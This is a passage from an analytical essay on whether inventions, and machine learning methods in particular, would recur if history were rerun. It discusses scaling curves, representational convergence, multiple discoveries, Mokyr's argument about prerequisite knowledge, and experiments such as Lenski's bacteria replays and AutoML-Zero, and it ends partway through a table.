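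If either theory is right, researchers in any history who trained large, flexible networks on human writing would find similar curves. Nobody has established which theory is right, and both could be partly right, but together they make it likely that steady improvement with scale would recur. This is evidence about the capability more than about the method. If many architectures follow the same kind of curve, researchers may have more choice of method, and a history could reach good machine translation without the transformer.

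That choice has a drawback, because the height of the curve matters even when designs share the same exponent. With an exponent of 0.076, making a network four times larger reduces the removable error by only 10 per cent. A design that reduced this error by 10 per cent at every size would therefore match the gain from a fourfold increase in size, and a company paying for the chips would have good reason to switch. The exponents may also differ slightly. Yi Tay and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), compared ten architectures and found that they scaled differently, so the best one at a small size was not always the best at a larger size.

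### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Different routes might also converge because of what networks learn. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This model is reflected in their representations, the lists of numbers they compute internally for inputs such as photographs or sentences. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and text are the shadows, and networks are supposed to recover the world that casts them.

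It makes no sense to compare two networks' numbers directly, because each network arranges them in its own way and the lists may differ in length. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each network places close together. They give photographs to a vision network and the captions of those photographs to a language network. For each item *i*, they list the *k* nearest items in each network and calculate the share that appears in both lists:

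score = average over all *i* of |A*ₖ*(*i*) ∩ B*ₖ*(*i*)| / *k*

A photograph of a lighthouse and its caption score 0.2 if two of the photograph's ten nearest photographs have captions among the caption's ten nearest captions.

Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks were more alike by this measure than those that performed badly. Language networks that predicted text better also agreed more with vision networks. But the highest agreement between language and vision networks was only about 0.16, where identical neighbours would score 1. Chance alone would give *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours among *n* items, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

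They suggest several reasons for it. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Consider a network that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs chosen at random. With enough data and a suitable network, the similarity it assigns to two observations *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

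PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

This quantity, pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If lighthouses and gulls each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, they would appear together in 1 per cent by chance. If they appear together in 5 per cent, their PMI is log 5. For a simple case of the argument from regularities, suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and one caption. The frequencies are then the same in pictures as in captions, so a network trained on either ends up with the same similarities.

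Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. Few captions mention everything in a photograph, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". When they used more detailed captions, the two kinds of network agreed more, as one would expect if missing information limits convergence.

### Retests of the hypothesis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can seem more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures compare the overall arrangement of all the items. On these measures, even unrelated representations score above zero, and the score rises with the number of values used to represent each item. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more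 pairs of layers, so it is more likely that at least one pair will match closely by chance. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, and recalculated the score each time, including the search for the best layers. A real score counted as above zero only if it beat nearly all the shuffled scores. After this correction, the convergence on measures of overall arrangement largely disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker finding the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's pupil, who wrote about relations between things.

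*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), by Koepke and colleagues, tested the agreement about neighbours with millions of items instead of 1,024. Agreement between language and vision networks fell when the researchers kept the number of neighbours small, but stayed stable when they set it to 1 per cent of the items. They conclude that the networks share coarse categories but not representations. Among a thousand photographs, a spaniel's nearest neighbours may be other dogs. Among millions, they may be nearly identical spaniels, and a caption such as "a dog on a beach" is too general to identify them.

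*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that this fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because a larger collection shrinks the neighbourhood around each item and so makes the test stricter. That seems right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data stayed in agreement when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in the same way.

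*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects to Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and overall structure. Their local measure uses only which items are near each other, while their overall measures also depend on exact geometry, so the comparison changes two things at once. When the paper compares relations alone, it finds convergence in the overall structure too. Agreement weakens as the measure depends more on exact distances. The two papers therefore disagree about how far the common structure extends, but both find little agreement about precise distances.

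It is less clear what the networks would be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on this, and notes that the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It objects that the endpoint Huh and colleagues describe, a probability distribution over events, is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

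*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds both to cows and to the grass that usually surrounds them, correlation can't settle whether it represents cows, grass or either. Two networks might agree because both rely on the grass. Their agreement would then reflect a regularity in the photographs people take rather than in the nature of cows. These objections leave only the modest conclusion that networks trained on very different data agree roughly about which things are alike, and more than chance would explain.

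### Attention and state-space models

Similar representations are evidence about what networks learn, whatever their design. Two designs that turn out to be the same are more useful as evidence about methods. Tri Dao and Albert Gu found such a case in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024).

State-space models come from control engineering, where engineers use them to track a changing system such as an aircraft. The model keeps a running summary of everything it has read. In the version that matters here, the summary *h* and the output *y* at step *t* are

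*hₜ* = *aₜhₜ*₋₁ + *Bₜxₜ*
*yₜ* = *Cₜ* · *hₜ*

Here *x* is the input, *a* is a number that controls how quickly old information fades, *B* determines how to store the new input, and *C* determines what to read out. Each summary contains the previous one, so we can substitute backwards until only inputs remain. The output at the second step, for example, is

*y*₂ = (*C*₂ · *B*₂)*x*₂ + *a*₂(*C*₂ · *B*₁)*x*₁

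In general, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. Each weight depends on how well the current *C* matches an earlier *B* and on how much that earlier input has faded since. Attention in a transformer works the same way, comparing a "query" from the current word with a "key" from each earlier word and using the match as a weight. Researchers can therefore compute the same function either one step at a time with a small memory or all at once with a table of weights for every pair of words.

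The equivalence holds only when the state-space model uses a single fading rate at each step and the attention omits the softmax, which turns the raw match scores into positive shares that add up to one. Ordinary transformers keep the softmax, and no fixed-size summary reproduces their attention exactly.

Still, the result suggests that there are fewer distinct methods than names for them. It also illustrates Hadari and Koberda's warning that we may fail to recognise a familiar concept in a strange system. An observer of another history might find only state-space models and conclude that attention never appeared, even though researchers there were computing nearly the same thing.

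The two lines of research were connected, however. Engineers had used state-space models since the 1960s, but the close match with attention depends on letting *a*, *B* and *C* change with each input. Gu and Dao introduced this to state-space language models in 2023 with Mamba, which they designed to compete with the transformer, then six years old. Dao had already written a widely used program for computing attention quickly. The mathematics would be the same in any history, but in this one, people who knew attention well were looking for an alternative to it.

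### Shared ancestry in machine learning

Most of the other evidence has the same weakness. *Developmental Principles* lists three possible explanations for apparent convergence in biology. Two lineages may have inherited the relevant genes from a common ancestor, evolved the same mechanism separately, or evolved different mechanisms with similar results. The networks in these studies share much of their ancestry, since their makers used backpropagation, trained them on graphics chips, often used overlapping data, and read the same papers. The 78 vision networks are therefore more like closely related *Anolis* lizards on neighbouring islands than like distantly related squid and humans.

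Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble human reasoning, which could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also mention the "hardware lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker's term for when methods succeed because they suit the available computers. Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes convergence to common training data, scale and training objectives.

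But common ancestry doesn't settle the matter, as *Pax-6* shows, because the inherited part may not cause the similarity. Huh and colleagues varied the architecture, the training objective and the data, and some agreement remained, so no single architecture can explain it. The comparison of language with vision is the strongest because the inputs are so different, but people chose the photographs and wrote the captions while looking at them. A more independent test would use data that people hadn't selected, or networks trained by something other than backpropagation.

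If networks with different architectures learn similar representations, then the data largely determine what they learn, and the architecture matters less. A history without the transformer could then produce models that group words and pictures much as ours do. The hypothesis would support the idea that a capability, and perhaps its internal structure, would recur. Even if the representations matched perfectly, this would not show that research methods converge, because researchers would have less need to find any particular method.

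Arthur's account of phenomena supports the argument from regularities, but he did not conclude that history would repeat itself. In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his book, he writes that a universe with different phenomena would have had different technologies. But he adds that if technologies had appeared by chance in a different order, the ones built from them would have been different too, and that the same would be true if people had uncovered phenomena in a different order.

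His example is the triode, a vacuum tube to which Lee de Forest added a third electrode in the early 1900s to detect radio signals better. By 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, had combined it with other parts to make an amplifier. Similar circuits produced the steady radio waves needed for broadcasting. The triode could also act as a switch, and engineers later wired such switches together into early computers, which nobody was trying to build when de Forest modified his tube. The regularities behind computing would have existed without the triode, but engineers would have had to start from other components at another time.

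Histories of machine learning could also differ at Mokyr's first stage of contingency, which is whether people acquire the relevant knowledge at all. The available chips limit which methods researchers can practically try, even though they don't change the statistics of French and English. Video games created much of the early demand for graphics chips, and without those chips researchers would have had much less reason to build the transformer. Without a games industry, researchers translating the same languages might have kept to other methods for much longer.

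## What do repeated inventions and separated societies show about inevitability?

A multiple discovery, or multiple, is one that two or more people or groups make independently. Sociologists have collected examples for a century, and writers who think technology follows a fixed course rely on them heavily. These writers also cite societies that developed similar tools without any contact. Such cases are the closest we have to reruns of history, so it matters how strongly they support the idea of a fixed course.

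### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the article *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The list includes photography, the steamboat and natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both worked out after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Ogburn thought that the existing culture supplies an inventor's materials and ideas. *Social Change*, an early analysis of his theory, summarised it by calling the existing culture the "mother of invention" and the achievement of a genius the inevitable product of the age.

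The sociologist Robert K. Merton went further, calling multiples "in principle the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one" in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. He thought that discoveries with only one discoverer needed explaining. Merton (1963) pointed out that historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all noticed multiples, more or less independently. He also believed that many potential multiples never come to light, because researchers drop their work when they hear that someone else has finished first. Kelly cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, in which 46 per cent believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 per cent three times or more. Some of them may have been too ready to see their own idea in someone else's paper, but the percentages are too high to dismiss.

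Barnett and colleagues cite three well-known cases of repeated invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found that they could make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. And on 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone. Barnett and colleagues report that the patent office recorded Bell's papers well ahead of Gray's, while Kelly writes that Gray applied three hours before Bell. Either way, the world would have had a telephone. The aluminium case is the most impressive of the three because the two men reached the same goal by the same method, even using the same solvent.

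The older lists are less reliable. Ogburn and Thomas credit the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some 1,800 years later and knew Archimedes' work. They include Galileo among nine claimants to the telescope, though he built his after hearing about a Dutch one. Wartime atomic research offers better evidence, because secrecy kept the teams apart. Kelly describes the physicist Spencer Weart's study of six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. Each team found the formula for whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself, but they wrote it differently, and only two used it in their experiments.

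Kelly adds two other kinds of evidence. People on separate continents made their early inventions in a similar order, and some modern trends have been hard to stop or divert. His example of such a trend in *Progression of the Inevitable* is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. However, we can't tell from one history whether a steady trend would have occurred in others, and chip makers came to treat Moore's law as a schedule they had to keep.

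### The Poisson model of discovery

Chance alone can produce a great many multiples. Suppose that 1,000 discoveries are within reach, and that each of 1,000 researchers makes one of them at random without knowing what the others are doing. Any one researcher has a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing a given discovery, so the chance that everyone misses it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. More generally, if a discovery has μ discoverers on average, the chance that exactly *k* people make it is close to

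P(*k*) = μ*ᵏ* e^(−μ) / *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution. When μ is 1, about 37 per cent of the discoveries have no discoverer, 37 per cent have one, and 26 per cent have more than one.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied this model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), imagining blindfolded people picking apples. The table compares the model with 264 multiples that Merton examined. The model's column assumes 1,000 possible discoveries, which also happen to yield about 264 multiples.

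| Independent discoverers | Merton's multiples | Poisson model, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The fit is good for such a crude model. The psychologist Dean Simonton later combined several lists, totalling 1,546 cases, and Kelly reports that these also followed a Poisson distribution. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are interchangeable, as we would expect if their inventions had to happen. But in the same model, researchers miss 37 per cent of the discoveries within their reach, so we should expect long lists of multiples even in a world where many discoveries are missed. The 37 per cent comes from the model, because nobody can count the discoveries that were missed.

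A missed discovery may only be delayed. If the discoveries stay within reach and another 1,000 researchers try, the share that nobody has made falls to e⁻², or 14 per cent, and a third thousand would cut it to 5 per cent. This fits the claim that inventions arrive eventually, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that they arrive in roughly the same order, because chance decides which ones people find in the first round.

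In the simple model, every discovery has the same chance of being made, so the telephone would turn up in 63 per cent of reruns whether one person or five had invented it in our history. Multiples tell us about reruns only if some discoveries are easier than others. Suppose half of them have 0.2 discoverers on average and the other half have 3. A discovery with several discoverers in our history is then probably an easy one, and it would recur in about 93 per cent of reruns, compared with 55 per cent for a discovery that had only one. The last row of the table suggests that discoveries do vary in this way, since Merton found eleven with six or more discoverers and the simple model predicts fewer than one, though historians may also have looked harder for rival claimants to famous discoveries. Still, the fact that both Bell and Gray invented the telephone is some evidence that it would recur,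 given what people knew in 1876.

### Mokyr's objection

Mokyr thinks that lists of multiples, like the question about Edison, are the wrong focus because both assume the existing knowledge instead of explaining it. A multiple shows only that the invention was highly probable for people who had that knowledge. Another economic historian had written that the play mattered in the history of the car industry, not the actors. Mokyr replies that there would be no *Macbeth* without the playwright. Someone else could have invented the telephone in Bell's place, but only in a society that already understood a good deal about electricity.

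He expresses this with conditional probabilities:

P(technique) = P(technique | knowledge) × P(knowledge) + P(technique | no knowledge) × P(no knowledge)

Suppose, for illustration, that inventors find a technique in 95 per cent of the histories where they have the relevant knowledge and in 1 per cent of those where they don't. If only 10 per cent of histories acquire the knowledge, the technique appears in 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 10 per cent of them. Repeated inventions are evidence that the technique is likely to be found once people have the knowledge, but not evidence of how often people acquire it. Knowledge also accumulates in steps. Mokyr calculates that if each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all ten is 60 per cent.

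Merton's own claim was also conditional. Kelly quotes him as saying that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate. Mokyr asks whether that knowledge and those tools would have accumulated at all, and gives examples of chance at each of his three stages.

Around 1820 Hans Christian Oersted noticed that an electric current turned a compass needle. Within two decades, several inventors in Europe and America had built telegraphs based on this effect, and Ogburn and Thomas list the telegraph among inventions made independently by more than one person. Mokyr considers the events after Oersted's discovery close to inevitable, but not the discovery itself. Without it, inventors could have persisted with telegraphs based on the chemical effects of a current, which a Catalan scientist had proposed in 1795. Claude Chappe's chain of signalling towers,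 which needed no batteries, could send a signal from Paris to Toulon in 12 minutes and covered 5,000 miles at its peak. Fast long-distance messages would probably have recurred, but perhaps by another method. But laboratories across Europe had both batteries and compasses by 1820, and it is hard to believe that everyone would have missed the effect for long.

An invention can be made independently more than once and still come three centuries late. Chemists first made ether in 1540, and in 1799 Humphry Davy suggested that surgeons might use nitrous oxide against pain, but no surgeon operated with ether until Crawford Long did in 1842. Patients had always needed pain relief, and surgeons didn't need a new theory to provide it, since nobody in the 1840s knew how ether worked. Ogburn and Thomas credit ether anaesthesia to five people between 1842 and 1846. Two of them were Londoners who had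 heard about William Morton's demonstration in Boston, but Long in Georgia and the Boston group seem to have been independent. The long delay counts against the claim by Barnett and colleagues that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place. They could answer that some unnoticed prerequisite was missing until the 1840s, but if they can always add a prerequisite afterwards, no delay could count as evidence against their claim.

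By the end of the First World War, engineers had three ways of producing continuous radio waves, and Mokyr sees no obvious technical reason why they had to settle on the vacuum tube. Its ability to amplify signals may have been one. The transistor is a clearer case of non-technical factors affecting which technique was developed. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, two German physicists working for Westinghouse in Paris invented it shortly after Bell Labs did. The United States invested heavily in semiconductors while it modernised its telephone network. France put its science funds into nuclear power instead, and Westinghouse, which saw no market for transistors in France, closed the laboratory.

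### China without the West

Mokyr's boldest claim concerns the first of these stages, and he tests it on China. Chinese scholars knew by the ninth century that a compass needle does not point exactly north, but they don't seem to have discovered electricity, let alone its connection with magnetism. In the tenth century one of them described four kinds of lens, but without Greek geometry the Chinese did not develop spectacles, telescopes or microscopes. When Jesuits brought European optics in the seventeenth century, Chinese craftsmen soon made their own microscopes, so they hadn't lacked the skill.

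He argues that European science depended on habits that did not have to develop anywhere. Scientists published their results, tested them by experiment, and insisted that two contradictory theories cannot both be true. He therefore doubts that a world without the West would have had digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. China might still have come up with inventions that need little theory, such as smallpox vaccination, the semaphore telegraph and aspirin.

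The objection to multiples is sound, but this conclusion is much less secure because it relies mainly on one comparison, which contact with Europe cut short. Even if China had no science of electricity by 1800, it might have had one by 2500. Mokyr acknowledges that it is hard to know what Asian science would have become if the West had left it alone. He also notes that the historian Kenneth Pomeranz thinks the Chinese had the basics of the steam engine.

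### Inventions that came late

People could have made other inventions besides ether much earlier. Mokyr mentions the wheelbarrow and barbed wire, which earlier societies could have built if anyone had thought of them. In *Cryonics and Technological Inevitability*, the cryonics writer Mike Darwin argues that the Romans could have flown hot-air balloons, because they made canvas for sails and awnings and could see embers rising from a fire. He also thinks Archimedes could have built a phonograph, which needs only a needle, a diaphragm, a horn, a crank and a soft surface such as wax.

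Both examples are weaker than they look. The Montgolfier brothers, who flew the first large balloons in 1783, came from a family of papermakers and lined their cloth with paper, which the Romans didn't have, to keep the hot air in. Although the phonograph's parts were ancient, Charles Cros in France and Thomas Edison in America both arrived at it in 1877, a year after Bell's telephone had first shown that a single vibrating diaphragm could reproduce speech.

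Divers recovered the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device, from a ship that sank around 80 BCE. Darwin counts 32 gears in it, which tracked the sun and moon. Mechanical clocks appeared in Europe more than a thousand years later. If Greek craftsmen already had such skill with gears, then a society can develop a technology without going on to develop the next one, and can later lose it.

We can recognise an invention as late only after somebody has made it. Histories therefore leave out useful devices that no one has thought of yet, like the potential discoveries that nobody makes in the Poisson model.

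### Separated societies

Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards who reached them in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities in grids around public squares, wove cotton, used money and built stone monuments. Both had monarchs, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a society's problems.

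One critic objects that the comparison between Spain and the Aztecs emphasises the similarities and plays down the differences. He considers the crucial differences to be the Spaniards' ocean-going ships and their much greater capacity for organised violence. The Aztecs also had no iron tools or wheeled vehicles, although people in Mesoamerica made small wheeled figures. Spain had not independently developed everything the two societies shared, since cotton and the zero both reached it from Asia. The comparison is therefore between the Americas and a large, connected part of the Old World, and it provides only one pair of separate cases.

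A determinist's best reply is that the two societies started with different resources. Mesoamerica had no horses or oxen, so a cart would have been far less useful there. Determinists expect similar results only in similar conditions, and reruns of a single planet's history would all have the same ores and coastlines. Separated societies should therefore differ more than reruns would, and similarities despite those differences are stronger evidence of inevitability. Mokyr finds it hard to say whether Chinese and American knowledge differed from Western knowledge by accident or because of the environment. But even the environment partly depended on history. Wild horses lived in the Americas until roughly 10,000 years ago, and hunters may have helped kill them off, so in some reruns the Aztecs might have had horses.

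Kelly offers a more systematic comparison, based on the archaeologist John Troeng's list of 53 prehistoric inventions that people made separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also made 22 of them. With a statistician's help, Kelly measured how closely the order of the inventions matched across regions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. He found 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 when he included the Americas.

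These figures are consistent with a fixed sequence of broad eras and no fixed sequence within them. If 52 inventions came in four batches of 13, with the batches always in the same order but the inventions within each batch in random order, an ordinary rank correlation between two regions would average about 0.94. Part of the agreement also follows from logic, since nobody could make an axe before learning to make a blade. Kelly thinks other regularities, such as metalwork always following pottery, have no obvious cause, but villagers in what is now Turkey hammered copper into beads before their region had any pottery.

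Troeng's list also can't be used to estimate how often an invention fails to appear, because it contains only inventions that appeared in all three regions. The blowgun illustrates the problem. Hunters in the Amazon and in Borneo developed it separately, with similar poisoned darts and the same unusual grip, with both hands close to the mouth. Kelly presents this as a prime example of convergence, but he also says that the blowgun was unknown outside the Americas and Southeast Asia.

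These comparisons are most useful for farming, pottery and cities, which arose several times in places with little or no contact. By the time people were building steam engines and generators, ships connected the continents. No second, isolated society industrialised, so we can't make the same comparison for electricity or computing.

### Shared knowledge in machine learning

Machine learning researchers share papers, chips and public code, so they have even more in common than nineteenth-century inventors did. When several of them find a method at about the same time, that is good evidence that none of them was indispensable. Mokyr's objection matters more the earlier the rerun starts. If it starts today, the shared knowledge already exists, so P(knowledge) is 1. But a coincidence between two laboratories in 2014 is almost no evidence that the method would be found again in a rerun from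 1500.

Shared knowledge creates a further problem even for late reruns. The Poisson model assumes that researchers choose independently, but a popular paper or a new chip can lead a hundred teams to try the same idea. Several may succeed within months, but in a rerun without that paper or chip, all hundred might look elsewhere. The early computer is better evidence because its inventors worked more independently. Konrad Zuse had a working binary machine in Germany by 1941, and Kelly notes that nobody in Britain or the United States noticed it for decades, yet engineers there built their own computers. Both sides drew on the same pre-war science, so this doesn't answer Mokyr, but it suggests that digital computers would appear in most reruns from the 1930s.

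Barnett and colleagues apply their argument about prerequisites to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. From the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, they infer that enough compute to train a model of that level first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. That delay is short compared with ether's. But the compute a model needs depends on the method, and they take the method as given. If some untried method could have produced an equally good model on the chips of 2012, then GPT-4 came ten years late, and their estimate would not show it.

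## What happens when invention is rerun in an experiment?

History happened only once, so nobody can count how often people would have missed the telephone or found an earlier route to GPT-4. In an experiment, researchers can start many copies of a process from the same point, let chance events vary, and count how often each result appears. They have done this with bacteria, songs, logic circuits, learning programs and, more recently, language models. The counts depend heavily on the starting conditions, because an experimenter can make almost any invention recur by supplying the right parts or asking for the right thing.

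### Bacteria and pop songs

Lenski's 12 populations of *E. coli* lived on small daily doses of glucose, in a broth that also contained citrate, which this strain cannot normally use when oxygen is present. Much of their evolution repeated. All 12 evolved to grow faster and have larger cells, but only one evolved to feed on citrate.

Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples along the way, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could restart that population from different points in its past, in work they reported in 2008. Over three sets of replays the ability evolved again 17 times, always from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later and never from the original ancestor. Some earlier mutation had apparently made the ability easier to acquire, so the chance of getting it depended on where the replay started. It also depended on what food was available. In 2016 another group, led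 by Dustin Van Hofwegen, grew the bacteria with little to eat except citrate and obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, some within about a dozen generations.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reran a cultural market instead. On their website Music Lab, which they described in 2006, about 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors chose independently, without seeing download counts. The others each entered one of eight separate worlds, which all started with no downloads, and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The songs that the independent listeners liked best seldom did badly in these worlds, and the ones they liked least seldom did well, but the rest could finish at almost any rank. One song ranked 26th among the independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in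 another.

All 48 songs existed in every world, so this experiment covers only Mokyr's last stage, whether people adopt something that is already available. By analogy, researchers in every rerun might know of a method that becomes standard in only a few.

### Logic circuits built from one gate

Brian Arthur tested his own account of recombination on a computer. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) began with a single part, the NAND gate, which takes two signals, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only when both are 1. Feeding the same signal into both inputs reverses it, which makes a NOT circuit, and a NAND followed by a NOT makes an AND. With enough NAND gates, an engineer can build any logic circuit.

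The program also had a fixed list of nearly 90 needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. A table of the correct output for every possible input defined each need. The program then repeated the same steps:

1. It picked up to 12 existing parts and wired them together at random.
2. It compared the result with the list of needs.
3. If the new circuit came closer to meeting some need than any existing one, or did the same job with cheaper parts, the program kept it.
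4. It then sealed the circuit into a single part, like a chip with input and output pins, which later steps could use.

Arthur and Polak call the last step encapsulation, and it makes complicated circuits possible. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 16 inputs, so it can receive 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different input patterns. It has 9 outputs, so it could respond to each pattern in 2⁹, or 512, ways. There are therefore 512⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible functions, or about 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴, and only one of them is addition. Random wiring almost certainly would not produce it in a run of 250,000 steps, but a program that already has smaller adders as parts is far more likely to succeed.

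Arthur and Polak's averages come from 20 runs of that length. In *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur writes that the same simple circuits emerged in different runs, but in a different order. As a result, the more complex circuits were often made of different parts. Each run also ended with some complex needs unmet, though not the same ones each time. Neither account gives the share of runs that reached each circuit, which is the figure we would most like to have.

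The order in which the program found circuits affected how it built later ones. NOT is simpler than implication, which tests whether "if *x* then *y*" holds, but in some runs the program found implication first and used it in dozens of other circuits. It used implication less and less once NOT and other simple parts were available. The starting part also made little difference, since runs that began with implication instead of NAND reached circuits of similar complexity.

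However, early leads were easy to overcome in Arthur and Polak's simulation. When a better circuit appeared, the program substituted it everywhere at once and without penalty, even inside larger circuits. Engineers who want to replace a standard part have to redesign whatever depends on it, and their customers may refuse to switch. The simulation therefore leaves out most of what could keep two histories different.

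### What happened without the intermediate needs

The list of needs mattered as much as the parts. A full adder adds two bits and a carry, like one column of long addition. Given a short list of needs chosen for building adders, including the full adder, the program built an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from that list, the program failed to build even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

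The full adder was not a strict prerequisite for the 2-bit adder, because the program sometimes found the 2-bit adder first even with the full adder on its list of goals. The program needed a goal that made it keep circuits useful for building either adder. A prerequisite graph with arrows only between technologies would leave out this effect of demand. A society might have every necessary component and still never build the intermediate device if nobody wanted one. Arthur suggests that radar might not have developed without the need for radio communication.

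The choice of needs also affected how quickly circuits evolved. With the full list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach a 4-bit adder. Arthur's book mentions that several runs evolved an 8-bit adder but omits that these runs used the shorter list, which makes the result look less dependent on the experimenters' choices than it was.

Arthur and Polak also replaced the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size, and the program did worse. It could not reach many of the complicated random goals. Addition suits this kind of search because the same pattern repeats in every column. That supports the argument from regularities, since recombination worked best on problems with a structure to exploit. But Arthur and Polak already knew how engineers build adders when they wrote the list of needs, so the program never had to discover that full adders were useful.

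### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment closer to rerunning machine learning, which aimed to find learning algorithms using only basic mathematics. Each candidate was a short program with one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions, and one to change the memory after seeing the right answer. The candidates could use up to 65 operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. The researchers chose operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, and excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

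The search started from empty programs. In each cycle it chose a few programs at random, copied the best of them, changed the copy, and discarded the oldest program. A change could insert or delete an instruction, alter one detail of an instruction, or rewrite a whole part of the program. Good algorithms were extremely rare. When the researchers generated programs at random for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one in 10 million did as well as a standard method, even though they had restricted the operations and fixed the programs' length to make good ones easier to find.

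Their best-known result is that the search rediscovered backpropagation. They made training data with small "teacher" networks of two layers, then asked the search for programs that could predict a teacher's outputs. When the search had only one teacher to imitate, it simply wrote that teacher's numbers into the program. With many teachers, such as 100, no fixed set of numbers would work, so a successful program had to learn. The one that evolved changed its first layer of weights *W* by

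Δ*W* = η(*y* − *ŷ*)(*v* ⊙ step(*Wx*))*x*ᵀ

*x* is the input, *y* the right answer, *ŷ* the prediction, *v* the second layer's weights, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each change. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. The formula sends the error back through the second layer, blocks it at any unit that was switched off, and uses the result to adjust the first layer. This is backpropagation for two layers, though the evolved program updated its second layer only approximately.

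This is much weaker evidence of inevitability than it sounds. The teachers were two-layer networks, so a two-layer network was the ideal answer. The search could use only the operations that such a network needs, including the step function, which is the derivative required here. The researchers also fixed the length of each part of the program to match the known solution. They report a single experiment and acknowledge that the teachers and the choice of operations favoured known algorithms. The result shows that blind search can assemble backpropagation when researchers have already selected the right pieces.

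They then removed most of this help. The search could now use 58 operations for predicting and learning, programs could be any length, and the task was to tell two kinds of object apart in small photographs. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat a two-layer network that the researchers had designed by hand. The best program classified 84.1 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 82.2 per cent for the network.

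That program made two copies of the image, added random noise to one and subtracted the same noise from the other, then multiplied the copies together through a table of weights. It still learned by gradient descent, changing each weight in the direction that reduces the error. It also scaled every gradient to the same length and combined the weights from all stages of training, two refinements that human researchers also know. But it had only one table of weights, so it was not a two-layer network and didn't need to send errors back through layers. When the search had more freedom, its best program belonged to the same family of methods as ours but had a different form, and it didn't need the rediscovery that had attracted attention.

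### How often the same technique returned

The most useful figures come from a third set of AutoML-Zero experiments. The researchers started with a working neural network, changed the training conditions to see which adaptations appeared, and repeated each search 30 times.

| Condition | Technique that appeared | Runs with the condition | Comparison runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few training examples (80 instead of 800) | Random noise inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
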